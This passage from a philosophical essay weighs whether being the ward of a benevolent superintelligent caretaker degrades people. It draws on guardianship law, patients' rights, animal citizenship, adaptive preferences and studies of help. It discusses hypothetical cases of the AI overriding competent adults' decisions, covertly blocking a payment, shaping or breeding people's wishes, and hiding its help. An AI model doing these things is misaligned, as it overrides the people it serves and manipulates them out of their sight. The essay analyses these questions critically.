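History does show that one party can care for another without controlling it. Husbands went on supporting their wives after legislatures let married women own property and make contracts. *Worcester* describes a protected nation that governs itself, and Gorsuch's suggestion of treaties follows the same pattern. So a defender of the caretaker can't justify locking the cliff path by pointing to the hospitals it runs. The defender has to justify overriding people's choices by the extra harm that this prevents.

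*Kagama* also shows how a guardian can create the helplessness it then uses to justify its rule. A caretaker could do this without meaning any harm. If it did everyone's accounts for fifty years, few people could do their own, and it could truthfully say that they needed it. This is partly the complaint about stunted abilities, but it also affects the argument about authority, because dependence that a guardian has produced is a poor reason to give it more power, even if it is a good reason for it to keep helping.

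Blackstone and the drafters of the Covenant described wardship as a benefit to the ward, and some of them probably believed it. People should therefore be very slow to accept that a real machine is as benevolent as the one in the caretaker case. This is a reason for caution about building such a machine, but it doesn't settle whether being its ward would be degrading if it really were benevolent.

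### Guardianship and Article 12

Some adults need other people to act for them. A man with advanced dementia can't manage his bank account, and someone has to decide whether he should have an operation. Traditionally, a court declares him incapable and appoints a guardian to decide in his best interests. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) interprets this to mean that states must abolish guardianship. It compares denying disabled people legal capacity with the earlier denial of it to women, particularly on marriage, and to ethnic minorities.

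The committee distinguishes mental capacity from legal capacity. Mental capacity is skill at making decisions, which varies from person to person. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and to exercise them with legal effect, and the committee thinks everyone has it by virtue of being human. Wards often keep their rights but lose the power to exercise them, so a man may own his house but be unable to sell it. The committee holds that poor decision-making skills justify giving people support, such as information in plain language or help from a trusted person they choose, but never justify taking the decision away. If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's "will and preferences", not on their own opinion of the person's best interests. The person also keeps the right to take risks and make mistakes.

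This is almost the opposite of the caretaker's policy. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities originally defined substitute decision-making by three features joined by "and": a person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against that person's will, and the decision-maker goes by the person's objective best interests. *General comment No. 1 (2014), Corrigendum* (2018) changed "and" to "or", so going by someone's objective best interests is enough. The caretaker would therefore be a substitute decision-maker when it blocked Ruth's payment, even if she had helped to appoint it.

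The committee gives two reasons for rejecting tests of whether a person can understand and weigh a decision. It says that authorities apply them in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and that they rest on the assumption that the inner workings of the human mind can be assessed accurately. Neither reason has much force against the caretaker, which could apply one test to every human being and read the results accurately. The committee's claim that people have legal capacity simply because they are human still applies, but the committee asserts this more than it argues for it. Carter's opacity respect is one way to support the claim, since it explains why even an accurate assessment might be inappropriate.

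States have found Article 12 hard to put into practice. Ireland is ending adult wardship under a 2015 law that took effect in 2023. Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015* reports that 326 wards had been discharged by the end of January 2026, while 1,472 remained. Of those discharged, the courts declared that 35 had capacity, gave 31 a co-decision-maker, and gave the other 260, about four in five, a representative to make decisions for them. The original deadline was April 2026, but the National Disability Authority now expects the last wards to have a declaration about their capacity by October 2027, according to its *Journey from Wardship to Supported Decision-Making*. In August 2026 the government told the UN committee that it would keep substitute decision-making where "necessary", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for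 disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026).

The Irish government is probably right that some such power has to remain. When a man has never been able to express a preference about surgery, whoever interprets his will is in practice deciding for him. But this exception is for people whose will nobody can find out, and it doesn't cover the climber, who has told the caretaker exactly what he wants.

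### Dependence as an ordinary condition

The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, who has severe cognitive and physical disabilities, doesn't speak and needs help with nearly everything. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argues that it is a mistake to base theories of equality on the idea of society as an association of independent adults, because everyone begins life helpless, most people become dependent again, and somebody has to look after them. She bases equality on the fact that each of us is "some mother's child", someone another person thought worth the work of caring for. This is as true of Sesha as of everybody else, so her dependence doesn't lower her standing.

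Alasdair MacIntyre makes a related argument in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). He objects that moral philosophers have written about the ill and disabled as "them", although all of us are disabled to different degrees at different times in our lives. He criticises Aristotle's portrait of the great-souled man, who is ashamed to receive benefits because receiving is the mark of an inferior. MacIntyre considers this shame a failure to acknowledge the truth about oneself. People become able to reason for themselves only through the care of others, and he thinks they need virtues of receiving, such as gratitude and courtesy towards a clumsy giver, as well as virtues of giving.

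This argument is uncomfortable for the objector, because some dislike of wardship may be the great-souled man's pride. A healthy professional who has never needed help to wash may find the idea of a caretaker far more humiliating than Sesha's family would. Such a caretaker would also relieve many tired people, most of them women, of work they now do for little or no pay.

However, the argument covers dependence better than it covers overriding people's decisions. MacIntyre describes networks in which people give as well as receive, though often not to those who gave to them. Humans could still do this among themselves, but they would receive from the caretaker without giving anything back. He also thinks good care teaches people to reason independently as far as they can, and teachers of that kind have to let their pupils act on their own conclusions.

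Kittay comes closer to defending the caretaker. She holds that unequal power is part of any relationship of care, and that it becomes domination only when someone uses it against the other's best interests and for purposes without moral legitimacy. The caretaker never acts against people's best interests, so it would not dominate anyone by this definition, whereas Pettit would say it dominated everyone. Her definition suits people like Sesha, who can't dispute a carer's opinion of what is good for them, but it is less suitable for Ruth, who can. In later work Kittay adds that care is complete only when the person accepts it as care. By that standard, the caretaker's hospitals mostly succeed, but a treatment forced on the woman who would refuse it may fail, unless she comes to endorse it.

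### The patient

Patients are probably the most encouraging comparison for defenders of the caretaker. They trust their lives to people who know far more than they do, and nobody thinks this lowers their standing. But patients can refuse treatment, are entitled to information about it, and can ask another doctor. These protections stop a doctor's knowledge from becoming authority over them.

A patient doesn't have to check what her doctor tells her before refusing treatment. English courts have held that a competent adult may refuse for a bad reason or for none, even if she will die as a result. This right would therefore survive under a superintelligence if the test of competence stayed the same. A patient now has to understand the main facts about a treatment, not everything her doctor knows. If she had to understand everything the superintelligence knew, no human would be competent to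 refuse any treatment.

The right to be informed is harder to protect. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Her doctor had not told her of a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would stick. The doctor believed that women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The shoulders did stick, and the boy was severely injured. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. Montgomery could prove what her doctor had left out because other obstetricians knew the figures, but if a superintelligent caretaker left something out, there might be no one who could notice.

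The value of information depends largely on whether anyone else can give a second opinion. A copy of the caretaker would help little, since it would probably make the same mistakes. A superintelligence from a different developer would be better, although two machines trained on similar data could agree for bad reasons. Human doctors could still compare the results of treatments without understanding the caretaker's reasoning. If 1,000 people with a heart condition take a drug the caretaker recommends and 20 of them die, while 90 die in a similar group of 1,000 who decline it, anybody can see that the drug is worth taking.

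But this check works only if some people are free to decline. If a caretaker treated everybody by force, there would be no untreated group to show whether the treatment was justified. Similarly, once it closed the cliff path, nobody would find out whether the climber would have fallen. Some people would die if they were allowed to refuse, but everyone else would have a reason to trust the caretaker that didn't depend on its own assurances.

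Of the three protections, the ability to refuse treatment matters most to a patient's standing. A patient who can refuse still makes her own choice, even if poor information makes it a risky one. Without that ability, she can receive a full explanation and a second opinion and still be given treatment she doesn't want. The woman who would refuse her treatment has lost this protection, so the caretaker's wards are more like people whom a hospital treats against their will than like ordinary patients.

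### Citizens who need interpreters

Citizens, unlike patients, have a say in making the rules under which others help them. It is hard to see how humans could have that say under a mind that understood their affairs much better than they did. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka discuss a gap at least as wide, between humans and domesticated animals, and propose that these animals should be citizens alongside us.

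Donaldson and Kymlicka model animal citizenship on the citizenship of people with severe intellectual disabilities, who may be unable to follow a political debate but still have likes, dislikes and a sense of how their lives are going. Someone who knows such a person well can learn to read these and speak for that person in public decisions. Donaldson and Kymlicka call this dependent agency, and they think dogs, horses and cows are capable of it. A dog's behavior shows whether it wants to go to the park and which dogs it wants to meet. As a citizen, it would have the right to live where it does, to receive medical care and to have its interests count when a city designs its streets. It would also have duties, such as not biting people.

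Gary Francione, a legal scholar, thinks we shouldn't have domesticated animals at all. He lives with rescued dogs and believes we must care for the animals that already exist, but he would stop breeding more, even if only two dogs were left in the world. Part of his reason is that animals are legally property, which their owners may value at almost nothing. But he and Anna Charlton argued in a 2016 essay that keeping pets would be wrong even if the law changed, which is the wardship objection applied to dogs. Their reason was that pets depend on humans to decide when they eat, where they sleep and whether they go outside, and would remain in this position however kindly we treated them.

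Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that dependence is undignified only if others respond to it badly, and that Francione's reasoning would also seem to condemn the lives of many disabled people. He can reply that nobody bred disabled people to be dependent, but then what is wrong is the breeding, not the dogs' position. Donaldson and Kymlicka have the stronger argument. Francione's remedy also makes no sense for humans, who existed long before any caretaker. The nearest equivalent would be to avoid building the caretaker, or to prevent it from making later generations dependent on it.

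Animal citizenship would still serve people poorly. A citizen dog goes to the vet whether it wants to or not, and humans decide what its behaviour means. If the caretaker interpreted people's interests in this way, it might take the climber's protest as a sign of frustration and give him a climbing wall. He would be a member of society whose interests counted fully, which is more than a pet has. But he does not need an interpreter, and appointing one would mean treating what he says he wants as mere evidence of what he wants.

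For humans to be citizens in the ordinary sense, the caretaker would have to accept competent adults' decisions about their own lives. Any interpreters people needed would have to be independent of the caretaker, because an interpreter with a stake in the outcome might misrepresent their interests. People would also need to be able to bring complaints in their own names before a judge other than the caretaker, which married women and the Cherokees could not do. They would need a share in writing the rules, including those about when the caretaker might use force. Even these arrangements would depend on the caretaker's willingness to comply unless people had some power over it, as the Cherokees found when nobody would enforce the favourable judgment in *Worcester*.

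*Zoopolis* contains another model that may suit humans better. Donaldson and Kymlicka propose treating wild animals as sovereign communities rather than citizens. On this view, humans should leave the animals to run their own lives, even though many will starve or be eaten, but may help with a disaster if they can do so without taking over. A superintelligence that followed this policy would deflect an asteroid or supply a vaccine to anyone who asked for it, but it would leave the cliff path open, and some climbers would die who would have lived under the caretaker.

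## Whether contented wards have a complaint

An open cliff path would suit the climber, but people born under the caretaker might not want one. Suppose the climber's granddaughter, Lena, has never seen the gate unlocked. The caretaker has overruled her four times, once about a medicine and three times about money, and she was glad each time. She knows people used to decide such things for themselves, and she thinks it sounds like a hard way to live. If everyone felt as she does, a welfarist could fairly ask what was wrong with the arrangement.

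Lena's contentment might show that her life is going well, or that nobody is denying her anything she is owed. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), the philosopher Jessica Begon distinguishes the two. A preference can be a poor guide to someone's interests, to her entitlements, or to both. The caretaker case stipulates that Lena's life goes well in every respect that doesn't involve rank or respect, so the question here is whether her contentment is a good guide to what she is owed.

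### The fox, the widows and the villagers

A person has an adaptive preference when limited options have led them to want only what is available. The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, whose *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's lack of interest doesn't justify keeping the grapes from him, because he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. This is a problem for defining justice as satisfying people's wants, since by that standard the fox loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him.

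Elster does not object to Stoics and Buddhists, who deliberately train themselves to want less. As Mongin (1991) explains, he regards their case as psychologically and ethically different from that of the fox, whose wants changed without his choosing it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that lack of awareness can't be the whole problem, since people don't consciously decide to be hungry either. He proposes that an influence undermines autonomy if it can explain the preference only while it stays hidden. For example, a cinema might flash single frames of an ice-cream advertisement during a film, so that people in the audience believed they wanted ice cream for its own merits.

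Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. He may be right about the preferences, since the ice cream could be excellent. But the cinema couldn't cite the queue as proof that the ice cream is good, and the welfarist is using Lena's contentment as that sort of proof.

Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave them up, Lena has never wanted to refuse the caretaker. One way to test her preference is to unlock the gate, let her refuse treatments and see whether she still prefers the old arrangement. If she changed her mind as soon as she had the choice, her earlier contentment probably came from not having it. Asking her to imagine the choice would be less reliable. Mongin doubts that people can always put a value on a society that is logically possible but out of reach, and Lena might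 be unable to do so for a world without the caretaker, although her grandfather could tell her about it.

The economist Amartya Sen compared what people said about their health with how healthy they were. Begon reports Sen's figures from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Widows were more malnourished than widowers, yet only 2.5 per cent of the widows called their health ill or indifferent, against 48.5 per cent of the widowers. A government relying on these answers would have sent its doctors to the men. If we apply Sen's test to Lena, a medical examination will confirm that she is as healthy as she says. We could also check whether she can refuse an injection, and find that she can't. But her inability to refuse is a deprivation only if people ought to be able to refuse.

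The philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers such a standard in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a list of things every person should be able to do and be. She met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy and weren't angry about them. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Another woman, Jayamma, never protested that she earned less than men for heavier work at a brick kiln. Nussbaum holds that such acceptance shouldn't shape a country's basic principles, because the women lacked things on the list.

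Nussbaum would discount Lena's contentment if wardship denied her something on the list. The list includes practical reason, and Nussbaum thinks people should see themselves as having equal dignity. But the disagreement between Lena and the objector is about whether a caretaker that occasionally overrides people violates either. Nussbaum also mentions that the women in Andhra Pradesh wouldn't choose to go back. That is stronger evidence, because it comes from people who have lived both ways.

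Begon therefore asks whether someone had an opportunity before rejecting it. A woman who never had the chance of comfort has not rejected it in the way a man does when he gives it up to enter a religious order. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, similarly assesses the options a person had rather than the one she prefers. Lena's contentment is weak evidence about whether people should be able to refuse treatment, because she has never been able to. Her grandfather's would be stronger evidence if he came to like the locked gate after years of climbing.

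The problem of adaptive preferences also affects the objector. Nobody alive has had a reliable and benevolent superintelligence to look after them, so people who say they would hate it are rejecting something they could never have had, like the fox who dismissed the grapes he couldn't reach. Begon's test covers only opportunities that are central to a good human life, and perfect care may not be one of them. Still, we should be less confident that we know how wardship would seem to us if we had tried it.

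### The risk of insulting the ward

Someone who tells Lena that her happiness doesn't count may be insulting her. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, the philosopher Serene Khader describes a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose because girls who finish school can't find decent jobs. The girl has judged her prospects correctly, but an outsider might think she has absorbed sexist ideas. Khader argues that theories that imply oppressed people are less autonomous give others a licence to overrule them.

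This criticism applies especially to the objector. He complains that the caretaker overrides people because it knows better than they do what is good for them. If he wants to take Lena's caretaker away because she doesn't understand her own good, he is overriding her for the same reason, and he has worse evidence than the caretaker about what is good for her.

Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but is careful about when to apply it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* quotes her definition, which has three conditions. The preference must be inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person must have formed it in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and we must believe that she might change it after examining it and living in better conditions. Khader warns against mistaking a choice between bad options for a wish. A woman who accepts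 a chance of HIV infection because she can't risk angering her husband is not indifferent to HIV. Another mistake is to assume that an unfamiliar way of life is a deprived one.

Lena's preference is adaptive by this definition only if wardship is inconsistent with basic flourishing. The objector also cannot assume that she would change her mind. He would have to argue with her and offer her some experience of another life, which is more respectful than diagnosing her preference as adaptive.

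Begon's distinction makes it less insulting to question a person's contentment. A widow who feeds her children before herself may understand her choice, and it may serve her interests as well as any other could, but that is no reason to give widows less health care. Likewise, we need not call Lena irrational to doubt that her contentment settles what wards are owed.

### Where the contentment comes from

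The wards might be content because they have adjusted to what they have, without anyone intending it. Or the caretaker might have shaped their wishes, or bred or designed people who would be content.

Adjusting one's desires to one's circumstances is often sensible. Begon cites Nussbaum's example of adults who have given up a childhood dream of being the best opera singer in the world, and nobody thinks their later ambitions are suspect. But people also adjust to bad conditions, so their contentment is weaker evidence that their conditions are good.

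It is more troubling if the caretaker shapes what its wards want. It might leave mountaineers out of children's stories and praise everyone who asked for its advice, until hardly anyone wanted to climb. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, retells a more drastic example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is less diligent but thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her. Afterwards she has the same attitudes as Ann, but only because the dean implanted them.

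Even if Beth approved of her new attitudes, that wouldn't help much, since hypnosis could produce the approval too. Colburn makes this point with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who has learned to want to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. Her wish to be obedient is more suspect than her reluctance to wash the dishes, even though the wish is a judgement about her other desires.

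In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the rulers breed a caste called the Deltas to serve the castes above them. Bales recalls that the rulers also show Delta babies flowers and then give them electric shocks, because "a love of nature keeps no factories busy". The Deltas' contentment comes from both breeding and shaping. Dogs are a purer case of breeding, because people turned wolves into animals that like human company over many generations, and no individual wolf's preferences had to change.

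How strong a ward's contentment is as evidence that wardship does not wrong her depends on how likely she would be to feel content even if it did. The figures in the table are invented.

| Source of contentment | Content wards per 100, if wardship doesn't wrong them | Content wards per 100, if it does | Effect of one contented report on the odds that nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| They adjusted unaided | 90 | 45 | Doubles them |
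| The caretaker shaped their wishes | 98 | 95 | Raises them by about 3 per cent |
| The caretaker bred them to be content | 100 | 100 | None |

If breeding guaranteed that people would be content under any treatment, their contentment would not be evidence that they were treated well. If it only made them cheerful by temperament, as many dogs are, their complaints or lack of complaints would still be some evidence of how they were treated. Shaping could make contentment as useless as evidence as breeding could, if it were thorough enough.

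Contentment can be worth having even when it proves nothing about the arrangement that produced it. A dog bred to enjoy walks still enjoys them, and a welfarist can count that enjoyment in full. But a caretaker that wanted to learn from people's contentment would have to avoid shaping their wishes and let some of them try living without its care.

### Willing servants and willing wards

Philosophers have discussed designed contentment mainly when writing about servants. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building robots that are as intelligent as people and want to do our laundry. Retrievers love fetching because people bred them to, and it isn't cruel to throw one a stick. Petersen thinks it still wouldn't be cruel if the dog were much cleverer. A passion for clean laundry may seem arbitrary to us, but the human taste for tea is arbitrary too.

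Petersen sets limits on this. He considers it plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires against that person's will, so he would condemn what the dean did to Beth. He also thinks that if a robot reasoned its way out of wanting to do laundry, making it continue would be slavery.

The objection he takes most seriously is that a laundry robot would have a poor sort of life, that of a "fool satisfied" rather than a "Socrates dissatisfied", in John Stuart Mill's terms. He answers that nobody has deprived this robot of a better life, because its only alternative was not to exist. Adding a contented creature with simple pleasures also doesn't seem to make the world worse, since otherwise every dolphin's birth would make it a little worse.

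Bales argues that creating willing servants would impair their autonomy. In his main case, the machine wants to serve and has no desires unrelated to serving. It vacuums because somebody wants a clean room, and all its other aims also derive from other people's. Even Hill's Deferential Wife has some wishes of her own. Bales thinks the machine would lack self-respect, and that its makers would disrespect its agency by making it a tool. Retrievers are different because they have many desires that are of no use to people, and they often want to keep fetching after their owners want to stop.

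Bales also rejects the defence that the servant is no worse off than if it had never existed. A husband who changes his wife's order to something healthier while she is in the restroom may wrong her even if she ends up no worse off. Bales agrees with the philosopher Gregory Kavka that a couple would act wrongly if they had a child to sell it into slavery, even if the child's life were better than no life. A ward bred by the caretaker could therefore have a complaint about how it made her, even though she owed it her existence.

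But the reasoning about servants doesn't straightforwardly apply to beings made to enjoy being served. Their aims need not derive from the caretaker's. One of them might love music, quarrel with her sister and build boats, while the caretaker arranged its work around her. By Bales's main criterion, the caretaker looks more like the servant. He also suspects that a creator could choose a being's goals without impairing its autonomy, if the creator did so for the being's flourishing and left it substantial freedom to decide how to flourish.

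Bales's argument does apply if the caretaker breeds out people's wish to decide for themselves so that nobody will resist its gates. It would then have chosen their desires to make them easier to govern, and they would find it hard to lose those desires because they would have none that conflicted with them. People who wanted whatever the caretaker thought best for them would have aims as derivative as the servant's. So his argument tells against breeding people to accept being overruled, but not against breeding people to enjoy being looked after. (Francione, who would stop breeding even happy dogs, would presumably object to both.)

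Petersen's defence also applies less well to wards than to robots. A robot-maker adds a creature to the world, whereas a caretaker that bred people would be deciding what kind of people came next. Petersen accepts that when we must choose between two possible people, we may at least prefer the one who will have the better life. This principle gives us a reason not to breed contented wards in place of people who would run their own affairs, but only if making one's own decisions improves a life.

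### The welfarist's best answers

Suppose the caretaker hasn't altered anyone's wishes. It answers every question about its methods, and at twenty each person spends a year in a region it doesn't govern. Everyone comes back, argues about wardship at length and concludes that it wrongs nobody. The welfarist can then say that nobody has a complaint if nobody would make one on reflection.

This is a strong answer. The objector might reply that people can be wronged without noticing, as the Deferential Wife is. But these wards have tried the alternative and thought it over, so anyone who still insisted they were mistaken would need to explain why his judgement was better than theirs.

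However, the answer requires near unanimity. If one person in a thousand still objected, there would be eight million objectors in a population of eight billion, and their neighbours couldn't waive their objections by being content, any more than Ruth's neighbours could give away her savings. If people could stay in the ungoverned region when their year was over, they would have an exit that the caretaker case doesn't include, so the conditions that make their contentment convincing would also make the wardship milder.

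The welfarist can also try to explain the objection away, perhaps by using Kolodny's suggestion that our dislike of inferiority comes from the pecking orders of other social animals. Low rank often meant less food and fewer mates, so natural selection could have made us hate being beneath others whether or not there is anything wrong with it in itself. The caretaker doesn't compete with anyone for either. On this account, people who recoil from being pets are responding to a danger that no longer exists.

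But if the climber's anger is suspect because of its origin, his granddaughter Lena's contentment could be suspect for the same reason. In a group with one overwhelmingly strong leader, followers probably often did better than rebels, so natural selection could have made people comfortable under a powerful protector.

The explanation weakens complaints based on wounded pride at no longer coming first more than it weakens complaints that don't depend on feelings about rank. For example, Ruth's promise to her cousin would be provisional even if she had never minded being anyone's inferior.

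Finally, a welfarist with an objective account of welfare can count equal standing as part of a good life, alongside friendship and knowledge. Lena's life would then lack something good, even though she doesn't miss it. The welfarist could agree that contented wards have a complaint and still hold that low status is bad only because it makes lives go worse.

Counting equal standing as part of welfare technically preserves welfarism, but it concedes most of the objector's point. The welfarist can no longer argue that the wards are no worse off because they are happy. He must also justify counting standing as part of welfare, which takes much the same argument he demanded from the objector. And he can't easily combine this reply with the evolutionary one. If our dislike of a low position is only a relic of old rivalries, it gives us no reason to think that equal standing is part of welfare.

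The welfarist can still trade standing against other goods. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* distinguishes autonomy as part of a person's well-being from autonomy as something that demands respect, even when respecting it is against her interests. Views of standing can be divided in the same way. Suppose that forcing treatment on the woman who would refuse it lowers her welfare by 10 units through lost standing and raises it by 30 through better health. If standing matters only as part of her welfare, she gains 20 units overall and the caretaker has done well by her. If standing also demands respect, she can accept that calculation and still object that the decision was hers to make.

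Some people who believe in a list of goods deny that a gain in one fully makes up for a loss in another. Gaining knowledge, for example, doesn't replace a dead friend. They would agree with the objector that the woman has lost something her recovery doesn't restore. But as welfarists, they might still let the caretaker degrade one person to raise the standing of three others. Someone who thinks that standing demands respect would say that the degraded person has a claim against this treatment, which the others' gains don't cancel.

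## What studies of aid and care show about self-respect

Nobody has lived under the care of a benevolent superintelligence, but researchers have measured how depending on other people's help affects those who receive it. Most of the studies measure self-esteem, confidence, shame or health, and hardly any measure self-respect separately from self-esteem. They are therefore better evidence about how a ward would feel than about whether she had given up something she was owed. They can still test whether being looked after makes people think less of themselves, as objectors tend to assume.

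### When help hurts

In 1982 the psychologists Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna reviewed the experiments on receiving help and proposed that its effect depends on what recipients think it implies about them. People who mainly take help as a sign that somebody values them feel better and readily accept it again. If they mainly take it as a sign that they have failed and can't cope, they feel worse, think badly of the helper and try harder to manage alone. Help that makes people feel worse can therefore make them more self-reliant, and a tactful caretaker might end up with more dependent wards than a rude one.

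*Feeling Gratitude and Depletion* discusses this theory alongside two others: people may dislike unrequested help because it restricts their freedom, or because it puts them in the helper's debt. The difference matters for the wardship objection, because a ward who resented a restriction might simply want to be free of it and think no less of herself.

Reactions also depend on who is helping. Fisher and Nadler found in 1974 that help was harder on people's self-esteem when it came from someone similar to them than from someone dissimilar, presumably because people compare themselves with those who resemble them. By that finding, help from a superintelligence would do unusually little harm to self-esteem.

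Studies of rank suggest the opposite. In 1996 Monica Schneider, Brenda Major and colleagues reported that African Americans who received unrequested help from a white person had lower self-esteem than those who received it from another African American. Maryland Smith (2021) describes four studies, one of them with consultants at a multinational firm, in which employees found unrequested help more threatening when it came from a higher-status colleague. Both sets of results may be right, because a manager is similar enough to invite comparison and senior enough for her opinion to matter. None of these experiments included a helper like the caretaker, which would be very unlike us but whose opinion would matter a great deal.

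According to *Dysfunctional Social Support*, support typically has bad effects when people receive it, but not when they only believe they could get it. This may be partly because people receive the most help when their lives are going badly. Still, the pattern is a reason to prefer a caretaker that waits for people to ask.

### Help that nobody notices

In a study published in 2000, Niall Bolger and colleagues asked couples to keep diaries while one partner prepared for the New York bar examination. The examinees felt less depressed after their partners reported giving help that the examinees hadn't noticed. Bolger and David Amarel later ran experiments with women who were about to give a speech. Advice calmed the women more when another student slipped it into a conversation than when she offered it openly, apparently because open advice implied that they couldn't manage.

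Most of these studies infer unnoticed help from a mismatch between two reports, where one partner says "I helped" and the other says "I got none". *Social Support and Common Dyadic Coping in Couples' Dyadic Management* notes that critics doubt such a calculated score corresponds to anything that happened. One partner may just have a poor memory. The same doubt applies to the sweeping conclusions some writers draw from this research, such as the claim in *Social Support at School for Students with Sensory Disabilities* that the benefits of support vanish once people know they are getting it.

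The benefits don't appear in every study either. In *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment*, unnoticed support from partners was associated with more depressive symptoms in women and had no clear relation to depression in men. The study can't show which came first, and partners may have done more for women who were already unhappy.

Culture also makes a difference. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* describes an experiment in which people did a writing task just before a stressful test. Asian Americans who wrote to a friend asking for support had a stronger hormonal stress response than those who wrote about a group they were close to. European Americans showed the opposite pattern. The meaning people attach to asking for help seems to matter as much as whether they notice the help.

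A caretaker could use the research on unnoticed support to learn how to hide its help. When it secretly blocked Ruth's payment for the vineyard, it protected her savings without lowering her confidence, so her answers to a questionnaire would not have revealed a problem. But according to three of the four accounts of paternalism, it still wronged her. People would therefore score highest on measures of self-esteem under the kind of care that most people would be angriest to discover.

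### Choice in care homes

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that nursing home residents were declining partly because they had almost nothing to decide. They tested this in a Connecticut home and reported the well-known experiment in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). The home's administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, offered them some choices and gave each of them a plant to look after. Residents on another floor heard that the staff were responsible for them, and received plants that nurses watered. Three weeks later, the residents with more choice were more alert and active and reported greater well-being.

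The design was weaker than its fame suggests. World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* records data from 45 residents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent. Each condition also had only one floor, so a particularly cheerful nurse on the fourth floor could have produced some of the difference. Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents who had received the message about responsibility had died, against 13 of the 44 others. A published correction then conceded that the difference in deaths fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. (By a simple calculation, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven, even if we ignore the problem with the floors.)

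Richard Schulz's experiment, also from 1976, separated control from predictability. Students visited people in a retirement home over about two months. Some residents decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted, some only knew the times in advance, some had visitors who turned up unannounced, and some had no visits. The residents who chose the times did better than those with unannounced visitors or none, but no better than those who only knew when to expect someone. Predictability may therefore explain benefits that people usually credit to control, and a caretaker could easily provide it by publishing its rules.

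Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents two to three and a half years later, after the students had stopped visiting. Those who had chosen their visits or known about them in advance had declined sharply, while the others had stayed much the same. The original study had only about forty people, so a few illnesses could have changed the result. Still, it suggests that people who lose a good arrangement may end up worse off than people who never had it, which is a risk for anyone who would try out wardship, or release from it, for a limited time.

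Residents in the two homes made only small choices, about plants, films and visitors. The experiments didn't test what would happen if residents could overrule the staff on anything important. A caretaker could let people make thousands of small decisions and still control the important ones, for example by locking the path to a cliff. If small choices are enough to keep people alert and cheerful, these studies support the welfarist, who can recommend a well-run wardship that offers them.

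### Aid and the shame of taking it

*More Than Money* (Abraham, 2017) sets out the design of an experiment in Nairobi that tested whether the description of a gift changes its effect. A team including Catherine Thomas and Nicholas Otis sent 400 shillings by phone to each of 565 residents of two informal settlements. A message told 189 of them that the money came from an organisation that helped the poor to meet their basic needs. Another 174 were told that it would help them to pursue their own goals, and 202 that it would help them to support the people they cared about. Everyone then answered questions about confidence and stigma and chose two of six short videos to watch. Two of the six were on business skills and four were for entertainment.

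The gift was worth about two days' wages. Both of the other messages left people more confident in their abilities and more hopeful of moving up in the world than the message about poverty did. Only the message about community reduced their sense of stigma and led significantly more of them to choose the business videos. Thomas thinks this is because people in crowded, poor districts depend on their neighbours' success, according to Stanford University's *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* (2020). In a separate survey, 1,400 potential donors were equally willing to give whichever message they read, so charities would probably not lose donations by dropping the language of need.

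The effect on confidence is encouraging for a caretaker, since changing a few sentences is easy. However, the team measured it within a single session. Every group also received both money and a message, so the experiment can't show whether taking aid had lowered anyone's self-esteem. The message about personal goals also assured people that "individuals are wise and know best how to help themselves". A caretaker that overrides people because it knows better could honestly tell them this only about matters it leaves to them.

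Later work in Niger suggests that no single wording will suit everyone. Thomas, Premand and colleagues found in *How Culturally Wise Psychological Interventions Help Reduce Poverty* that an intervention built on the idea of independence changed only people's inner thoughts and feelings.

Another trial in Kenya, reported in *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*, tested whether people benefit from getting the kind of aid they prefer. Researchers first found out how much cash each person valued as highly as a particular programme, such as a gift of poultry. They then randomly assigned people to receive either the programme or its cost in cash. Those who got the option they valued more did no better in food security, psychological well-being or feelings of autonomy, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out any sizeable benefit.

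People in the trial got their preferred aid by luck, not by choosing it, like a ward whose wishes happen to match her caretaker's plan. The trial shows that such a match may add little to how free people feel, which seems to weaken the wardship objection. But it didn't test how they would have felt if they had made the choice themselves.

Robert Walker and colleagues interviewed people living in poverty in Uganda, India, China, Pakistan, South Korea, Britain and Norway about shame. They wanted to test Amartya Sen's suggestion that shame is part of poverty everywhere, even though the standard of living that counts as poor varies enormously. In all seven countries people described feeling ashamed, and many despised themselves for being poor. The samples were small and not random, so we can't estimate from them how common the feeling is. But Norwegians on fairly generous benefits described much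 the same feelings as Ugandan farmers.

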